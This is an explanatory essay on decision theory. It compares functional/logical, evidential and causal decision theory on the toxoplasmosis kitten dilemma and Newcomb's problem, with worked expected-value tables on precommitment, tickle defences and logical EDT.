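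In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, criticises this step. He argues that if FDT in fact outputs "pet", then supposing that it outputs "refrain" means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and there is no good model of how to do that. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that FDT refrains would imply both that you are healthy and that you are ill.

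Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a correct graph, and they admit that nobody knows how to construct one in general. That is a large gap in the theory, but it matters little here, because it is hard to think of any plausible graph in which whether you have a parasite depends on the output of a function.

### What the choice tells an LDT agent

Arbital then discusses what an LDT agent should believe about its own health. If all LDT agents refrained from petting the kitten, refraining would indicate only the base rate of 15%, as it would in a population of EDT agents. An LDT agent that refrained would therefore not get even the good news for which an EDT agent gives up the kitten.

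LDT agents pet the kitten if they would enjoy it. The study's 20% figure may not apply to them either, because the experimenters had told its subjects about toxoplasmosis. Some may have avoided the kitten out of needless worry, leaving a group of petters who were unusually keen. An ideal LDT agent that knows the kitten is safe doesn't have this worry. Arbital suggests that it should compare itself with petters in a control experiment, where subjects meet a safe kitten and hear nothing about the disease.

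In the hypothetical table of 4,000 subjects, 500 of the 2,000 people who are not fond of cats petted the kitten. Suppose that without the warning another 500 of these 2,000 would have petted it, and everybody else would have behaved the same. The control experiment would then have 2,500 petters, of whom 425 are infected, so an LDT agent that pets should put its risk at 17%, not 20%.

Arbital adds that a CDT agent with ratification might reason the same way, since it can treat its own choice as evidence about other CDT agents. The case is harder for real people who merely admire LDT, because hearing about the parasite may spoil their enjoyment of even a safe kitten, which would make the control group the wrong comparison for them.

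The 17% also assumes that LDT agents differ in how much they like kittens. If petting were worth 1,000 to every agent, they would all pet, and the rate of toxoplasmosis among those who pet would be just the base rate of 15%. So an LDT agent learns about its own tastes from its choice, which leads to a problem that Arbital admits LDT has not solved.

### An agent that doesn't know what it enjoys

Suppose that the parasite changes your utility function so that you enjoy petting kittens more. Seeing yourself pet one is then evidence about your utility function, and therefore about your health. But FDT's formula includes a complete description of the agent, including its utility function. An ideal FDT agent already knows how much it likes kittens, so it can learn nothing by watching itself. If it were fond of them, it would put its risk at 25% from the start.

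People don't know themselves this well, and Arbital concedes that uncertain self-knowledge "has yet to be formalized in logical decision theory". Adding something like ratification might help, but it might also introduce the endless loops and exploitable randomising that cause problems for CDT in Death in Damascus.

Some critics in online discussions think the question is confused. They say an agent with a hidden "disposition" to pet kittens is running some procedure other than FDT, one that can operate while unsure of its own workings. Because an exact formula defines FDT, they argue, it makes no sense to ask what FDT would do with a quirk that the formula leaves out. They are right about the ideal agent, but their argument leaves people who are unsure of their own tastes without any advice from FDT.

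Yudkowsky and Soares take an FDT agent to be certain that it follows FDT, but Schwarz can't find their reason. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act", which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. That might suit the kitten case better, since a person can be unsure what kind of agent they are. The agent would still have to treat the supposition as a counterfactual and hold infection fixed. If it treated the supposition as evidence about infection, being the kind of agent who pets would be a bad sign, as it is for EDT.

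Yudkowsky and Soares offer a partial treatment in their model of the smoking lesion. Applied to the kitten, the model gives you one of two possible utility functions. Petting is worth 1,000 to you if you are infected and −1 if you are not. Your calculation uses one of these functions, but you can't tell which. The graph therefore contains two logical nodes, one for each version of you, and infection determines which node controls your action.

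The output of the version that likes kittens makes a difference only if you are infected, so choosing to pet gains *p* × 1,000, or 150 if *p* is 15%. This version therefore pets the kitten, and the other refrains for a similar reason. In this model everybody who pets is infected, so petting is conclusive evidence of infection, yet FDT still recommends petting to the version that enjoys it.

The model even handles the cure without ratification. The version of you that likes kittens makes the choice only when you are infected, so it buys the cure, and the other version doesn't. But this works because there are just two possible utility functions and the agent's graph includes both, and real uncertainty about one's tastes is rarely that simple. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion contrived and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

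Recent work on related questions doesn't seem to have closed the gap. Sjölander gives each agent a variable for its own picture of the world, separate from the facts, which could naturally include mistaken beliefs about itself. He uses this variable to define EDT, CDT and a new "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise their estimate of their own counterfactual utility, but he doesn't use it to define LDT. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes the formal study of uncertainty about one's own values as underdeveloped. It investigates when an agent should put effort into refining its values, not what the agent should infer on finding its hand already reaching for the kitten.

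## Whether the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem

One act dominates another if it leaves you better off however things stand. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem dominates taking one, just as petting the kitten dominates leaving it alone. In his 1969 paper, Robert Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, described two similar cases, one about a vaccine and one about a pair of brothers. He assumed everybody would choose the dominant act in those cases, whatever it was a sign of, and he asked people who take only one box what difference makes it right to follow dominance there but not in Newcomb's problem.

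The kitten belongs with Nozick's other cases, so anyone who would pet it but take only one box owes him an answer.

Nozick made the question harder by specifying how the predictor works. He agreed that you should take one box if your choice caused the prediction backward in time, or if the predictor could see the future, but he ruled out both. His predictor examines you beforehand with complicated apparatus and works out what a person in your state will choose. Your earlier state explains both the prediction and your choice, and your choice does not explain the prediction. That makes the state a common cause, like the infection in the kitten's graph.

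### The case for a shared structure

| | Newcomb's problem | The kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Your state when the predictor examined you | Infection |
| Large stake | Whether the opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Whether you lose 10,000,000 |
| Sure gain | $1,000 | 1,000 units of pleasure |
| Dominant act | Take both boxes | Pet the kitten |
| Act that is good news | Take one box | Leave the kitten alone |

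According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In both problems, something you can't influence has already decided the large stake, and you then choose whether to take a small gain. CDT recommends taking the small gain in both cases, and EDT recommends giving it up. Two-boxers commonly use this as an argument against one-boxing. The philosopher James Joyce, for example, held that refusing to smoke is clearly irrational and that taking one box is irrational by analogy. On this view, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. In 2016, Arbital described the view that the two problems share a structure as widespread among decision theorists.

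Everitt and colleagues give a formal version. Their agents have a hidden state, consisting of facts about themselves that they can't observe, which may influence both what they do and what happens to them. A problem resembles Newcomb's if P(*s* | *a*) differs from P(*s*) for some state *s* that the act *a* does not affect. The kitten problem meets this condition. In their example, half of all agents are infected, and infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, against 0.2 for healthy ones. Petting is worth 1 and infection −10:

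- EDT: petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and refraining 0.2 × (−10) = −2.
- CDT: petting is worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, and refraining 0.5 × (−10) = −5.

The same formulas apply to Newcomb's problem. Under EDT, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, because people who take one box then have a chance of getting $1,000,000 that is more than 0.1 percentage points higher, and that difference is worth more than $1,000. Everitt and colleagues think such problems are fairly common, since spouses, employers and parents often predict people's behaviour better than chance.

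Yet they also hold that the best choices are to pet the kitten and take one box, since these yield the most utility. So in their view, two problems can satisfy the same formal condition but call for opposite responses to it.

Some evidentialists accept the analogy but reach the opposite conclusion to Joyce's. One participant in an online discussion imagined a lesion whose presence had always matched people's choices about smoking, however they had reasoned. A smoker in that world would be right to conclude that they had the lesion, and calling this bad luck would be like taking both boxes and then complaining that the opaque one was empty.

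Leaving the kitten alone looks more sensible if everyone who has petted a kitten, whatever their reasons, has turned out to be infected. But that pattern is hard to explain unless the parasite is in effect predicting decisions, which would make it much more like Newcomb's predictor.

### Predictors and parasites

The article *Newcomb's Problem* gives LDT's answer to Nozick, which is that the output of your decision algorithm affects both your act and the prediction. In the toxoplasmosis dilemma, infection can change one of the algorithm's inputs, how much you enjoy kittens, but it doesn't depend on the algorithm's output. Both problems have a common cause, but in Newcomb's problem that cause includes the calculation whose result you are choosing.

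This also explains why an LDT agent rejects the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem but accepts it in the toxoplasmosis dilemma. The argument assumes that you can vary your act while the state of the world stays the same. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares consider only two scenarios: taking one box with a 99% chance that it is full, worth $990,000, or taking both with a 99% chance that the opaque box is empty, worth $11,000. With the kitten, the risk is the same whether or not you pet it, so the dominance argument works.

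Whether the dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor makes its predictions. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, imagines a study that finds a gene in most people who take both boxes and in nobody who takes only one. The predictor looks only at your DNA and fills the opaque box if you lack the gene. This version of Newcomb's problem has a causal graph much like that of the kitten case. Neither the gene nor the parasite models your reasoning, so an FDT agent should apparently take both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one. Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* adapts this into a case meant to bring out the intuition that you should take one box even in a medical problem. If you share that intuition, LDT's answer to Nozick can't be your whole reason for one-boxing.

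The philosopher Will MacAskill raises a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that FDT does not recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be one of the theory's attractions. The objection has some force because everyday predictors may not reproduce any of your reasoning. For example, an employer may judge your honesty from your references alone.

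MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes abruptly between nearly identical cases. Defenders reply that CDT's advice does too. If a coin flip determines which of two causal structures you face, a tiny change in the coin's bias can reverse CDT's advice even though the overall evidence is the same.

Nozick's description of Newcomb's problem doesn't determine what an LDT agent should do, because the predictor might work through the agent's reasoning to its conclusion or might only detect some marker that two-boxers tend to have.

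### Deciding in advance

In his 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky argues, without assuming LDT, that the problems differ. If a CDT agent could bind itself to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, it would do so, because this would make the million much more likely. If it could bind itself not to smoke before any cancer has spread, it would decline, because it would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving its health.

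Arbital extends the argument to EDT and the kitten. If asked in advance, both EDT and CDT agents would want to commit to taking one box, though a CDT agent would insist on committing before the predictor examines it. Both would also want to commit to petting the kitten. Arbital concludes that the two problems differ in structure, because even the theories that treat them alike at the moment of choice prefer opposite kinds of commitment.

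In Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and signing leads it to predict one-boxing.

| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
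| Don't sign, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The CDT agent signs, and would do so at any price below $499,000. An EDT agent saves its money, since it will take one box anyway. (The CDT figures for not signing assume a 50% chance that the box is full. An agent that foresaw its own two-boxing would expect only about $11,000 without the contract, and would pay up to $989,000 for it.)

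In the kitten case, the EDT agent needs the contract, because a CDT agent will pet the kitten anyway. If committing to pet the kitten were not evidence of infection, an EDT agent that expects to refuse should be willing to give up as much as 1,000 units for the contract.

A causal theorist can reply that signing a contract early and taking one box later have different effects. Signing causes the million to be in the box, while taking one box after the prediction only gives up $1,000. CDT's advice is consistent because it recommends the act with the best effects each time. The same point appears in online discussions of CDT agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent would arrange to take one box against any predictor who examined it after the rewrite, but would still take both against a predictor who had examined it before.

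This reply seems right as a defence of CDT. The precommitment argument can't show a CDT agent facing filled boxes that it should take only one. But it does show that the two problems differ, even by CDT's standards, because your settled dispositions causally affect what is in the opaque box but not whether you are infected. Philosophers still dispute whether this gives you any reason to take one box once the prediction has been made.

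The argument is weaker for EDT. If the parasite makes people fonder of cats, infected people should also be more eager to sign up to pet a kitten, so signing would itself be evidence of infection. Signing before you see the kitten doesn't help, because you may already be infected. Arbital therefore adds a condition that you commit to petting "if this is what the average subject prefers". You then sign because of what other people enjoy, not because you are fond of cats.

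The condition works only if people who dislike kittens also sign, since otherwise signing would again be evidence that a person loves cats. An agent that can sign for reasons unrelated to its own fondness could presumably pet the kitten for those same reasons, without a contract. A cleaner test would be to offer the contract before anybody could have caught the parasite. If cat lovers were no more likely than others to catch it later, signing would not be evidence of infection, and an EDT agent could commit to petting the kitten.

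### Treating a whole policy as evidence

Precommitment helps an EDT agent with the kitten only if choosing a policy isn't itself bad news. Everitt and colleagues show what can happen when an agent treats its policy as evidence. They extend EDT to a series of choices in two ways. An act-by-act agent updates only on its next action, while a whole-policy agent updates on everything it would do, including in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one extension, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its own choices as evidence when it evaluates them.

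| | EDT, act by act | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With the contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| With a chance to look inside | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| The kitten | Refuse | Refuse | Pet |
| The kitten, with a doctor | See the doctor, refuse | Skip the doctor, refuse | See the doctor, pet |

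The EDT agents avoid looking into the opaque box because they know they would take both boxes if they saw its contents. In the model, the act-by-act agent would give up as much as $489,000 to avoid looking. By contrast, a conclusive blood test would help an EDT agent in the kitten problem, because the agent would then pet the kitten whatever the result.

In the version with a doctor, half of all agents are again infected. The doctor removes any infection for a fee of 4. Among agents who skip the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten, but infected ones meet one only 20% of the time. Both EDT agents would refuse to pet it, since an agent that meets a kitten and refuses has only a 1 in 21 chance of infection.

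The act-by-act agent sees a 40% chance of meeting no kitten if it skips the doctor, which would mean that it was infected, and a 60% chance of meeting one. Skipping is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The whole-policy agent starts by conditioning on the fact that it would refuse a kitten. This lowers its chance of meeting no kitten to 10/31, which the appendix misprints at one point as 20/31. Skipping the doctor is then worth

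10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

It skips the doctor because of good news about a kitten it may never meet.

This result seems to rest on an incidental feature of the model. Every agent must act twice, so one that meets no kitten still performs an idle second action, "yes" or "no", and the calculation gives each a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on "no" then excludes half of the infected agents who met no kitten, although their idle action has nothing to do with petting. If "no" is certain when there is no kitten, skipping the doctor is worth −210/41, or about −5.1, and the whole-policy agent sees the doctor too. It switches to seeing the doctor when the probability of "no" without a kitten reaches about 0.62.

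A different example restores the contrast. Suppose infected agents seek out cats and always meet a kitten, while healthy ones meet one 20% of the time. The doctor charges 3, and idle actions carry no information. The act-by-act agent now values skipping the doctor at about −3.3, so it pays the fee. The whole-policy agent values skipping at about −1.7, so it doesn't pay. Yet if all agents skipped the doctor and refused kittens, they would lose 5 on average.

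### The price of the tickle defence

Eells held that his tickle defence makes evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If he is right, an evidentialist can't use the defence to justify petting the kitten and still take one box. Huttegger illustrates Eells's idea with a literal tickle, which you feel in your left little finger only when the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel it, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box.

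Eells's metatickle does the same job for a rational person. Once you know it, the chance of the million is some number *q* whichever act you choose:

- Taking one box is worth *q* × 1,000,000.
- Taking both is worth *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, reached the same conclusion by considering the end of deliberation. At that point, your choice follows from your final beliefs and desires, so it gives you no evidence beyond what they already provide.

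The defence also requires about equally precise self-knowledge in the two problems. It must shrink a gap of 98 percentage points to below 0.1 with a 99% reliable predictor, and a gap of 10 points to below 0.01 with the kitten, roughly a thousandfold reduction in each case. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* disputes Eells's claim that EDT and CDT would always agree after ideal deliberation, but accepts that they would agree once the evidential link had gone, in problems where the rational act is dominant. A causal theorist considers petting the kitten and taking both boxes to be rational and dominant.

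The tickle defence thus seems to give EDT the same answers as CDT in both problems. To avoid this result, an evidentialist must explain why self-knowledge stops your choice from being evidence about the infection but not about the prediction.

One online exchange suggests how the kitten problem differs from Newcomb's problem. If a predictor went only by whether you had usually said you would take one box, EDT would recommend taking both, because you remember what you said. But if predictors worked like this, everyone would praise one-boxing and then take both boxes, and the predictions would nearly always be wrong. A predictor with a good record has to track your final choice, including any effect that noticing your own urges has on it. The kitten problem doesn't require the parasite's presence to track your final choice in this way. The problem could include an effect of the parasite that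 persists despite self-knowledge, such as weakened self-restraint, but the study's two infection rates don't imply one.

### One principle for both problems

If you know your beliefs and desires, and condition on the decision they lead to, you could both pet the kitten and take one box. You can know your beliefs and desires without yet knowing that decision, just as you can know two numbers before you have added them. If infection affects your choice only through your desires, then once you know your desires, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether you are infected, so you should pet the kitten. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has worked through the same decision, so the prediction remains correlated with the choice you have not yet made, and you should take one box.

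Participants in online discussions call this "logical EDT", meaning EDT with a model of the world that includes uncertainty about logical facts. One of them suggests treating yourself as deciding what your reasoning will conclude, not what your body will do. Suppose you follow your conclusion 90% of the time and otherwise act on an impulse that is equally likely to go either way. If a perfect predictor foresees your final act, concluding that you should take one box gives you a 95% chance of the million, compared with 5% for concluding that you should take both. Even if the parasite sways your impulses, your conclusion wouldn't necessarily be evidence of infection.

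"Logical CDT" would instead intervene on the output of the algorithm, as FDT does. Logical EDT and logical CDT should differ when some logical fact influences both your decision and something else you care about, because only logical EDT would treat your decision as evidence about that fact. The same participant tried to construct such a case, in which an unknown law of physics influences both whether agents chew gum and how many planets there are. The attempt failed because the law would affect gum-chewing through the impulses that evolution produces, so an agent that already knew its impulses would learn nothing about the number of planets from chewing gum.

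Another participant replied with a poker game in which showing a low card helps you in the current hand but would hurt you in hands where you held a high one. An EDT agent that has seen its low card will show it, but an agent that chose its policy before the deal might not. The game distinguishes logical EDT from theories that choose a policy in advance, but not from a logical CDT that also uses everything it now knows. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All* likewise rejects plain EDT but proposes building evidential reasoning into timeless or updateless decision theory, two members of the LDT family.

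FDT needs a graph of what depends on an algorithm's output. Logical EDT needs probabilities for what that output might be, but ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so it can't represent uncertainty about the output of an algorithm whose inputs are fully known.
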